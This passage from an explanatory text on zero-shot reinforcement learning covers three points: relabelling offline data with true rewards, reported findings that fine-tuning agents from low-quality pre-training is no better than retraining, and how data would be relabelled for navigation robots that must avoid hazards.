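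Sikchi and colleagues labelled the same data with either the true reward or the approximation that the agent's features could express. With each set of labels, they trained a new critic and searched for a task vector. The true reward gave consistently better results, so relabelling the data could recover information about the task that the features had lost.

*Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning from Low Quality Data* compares data and weights more directly. It trained agents on a small, poor dataset, then fine-tuned them on a much better one and compared them with new agents trained only on the better data. After 250,000 learning steps, the fine-tuned agents were no better than the new ones, and the paper recommends retraining instead. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* reports the same result. The first training phase used no task reward, so an old reward can't explain why the copied weights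 didn't help. The first networks may have learned very little from the poor dataset.

For the navigation robots, relabelling would be fairly easy. A simulator can calculate progress towards a goal from the recorded positions, and the hazard costs stay the same. Engineers would have to include data from early in pre-training, when the robot still hit hazards often. Once the robot has learned to avoid hazards, it records few collisions, so its later data alone would provide little evidence for training a new cost critic.
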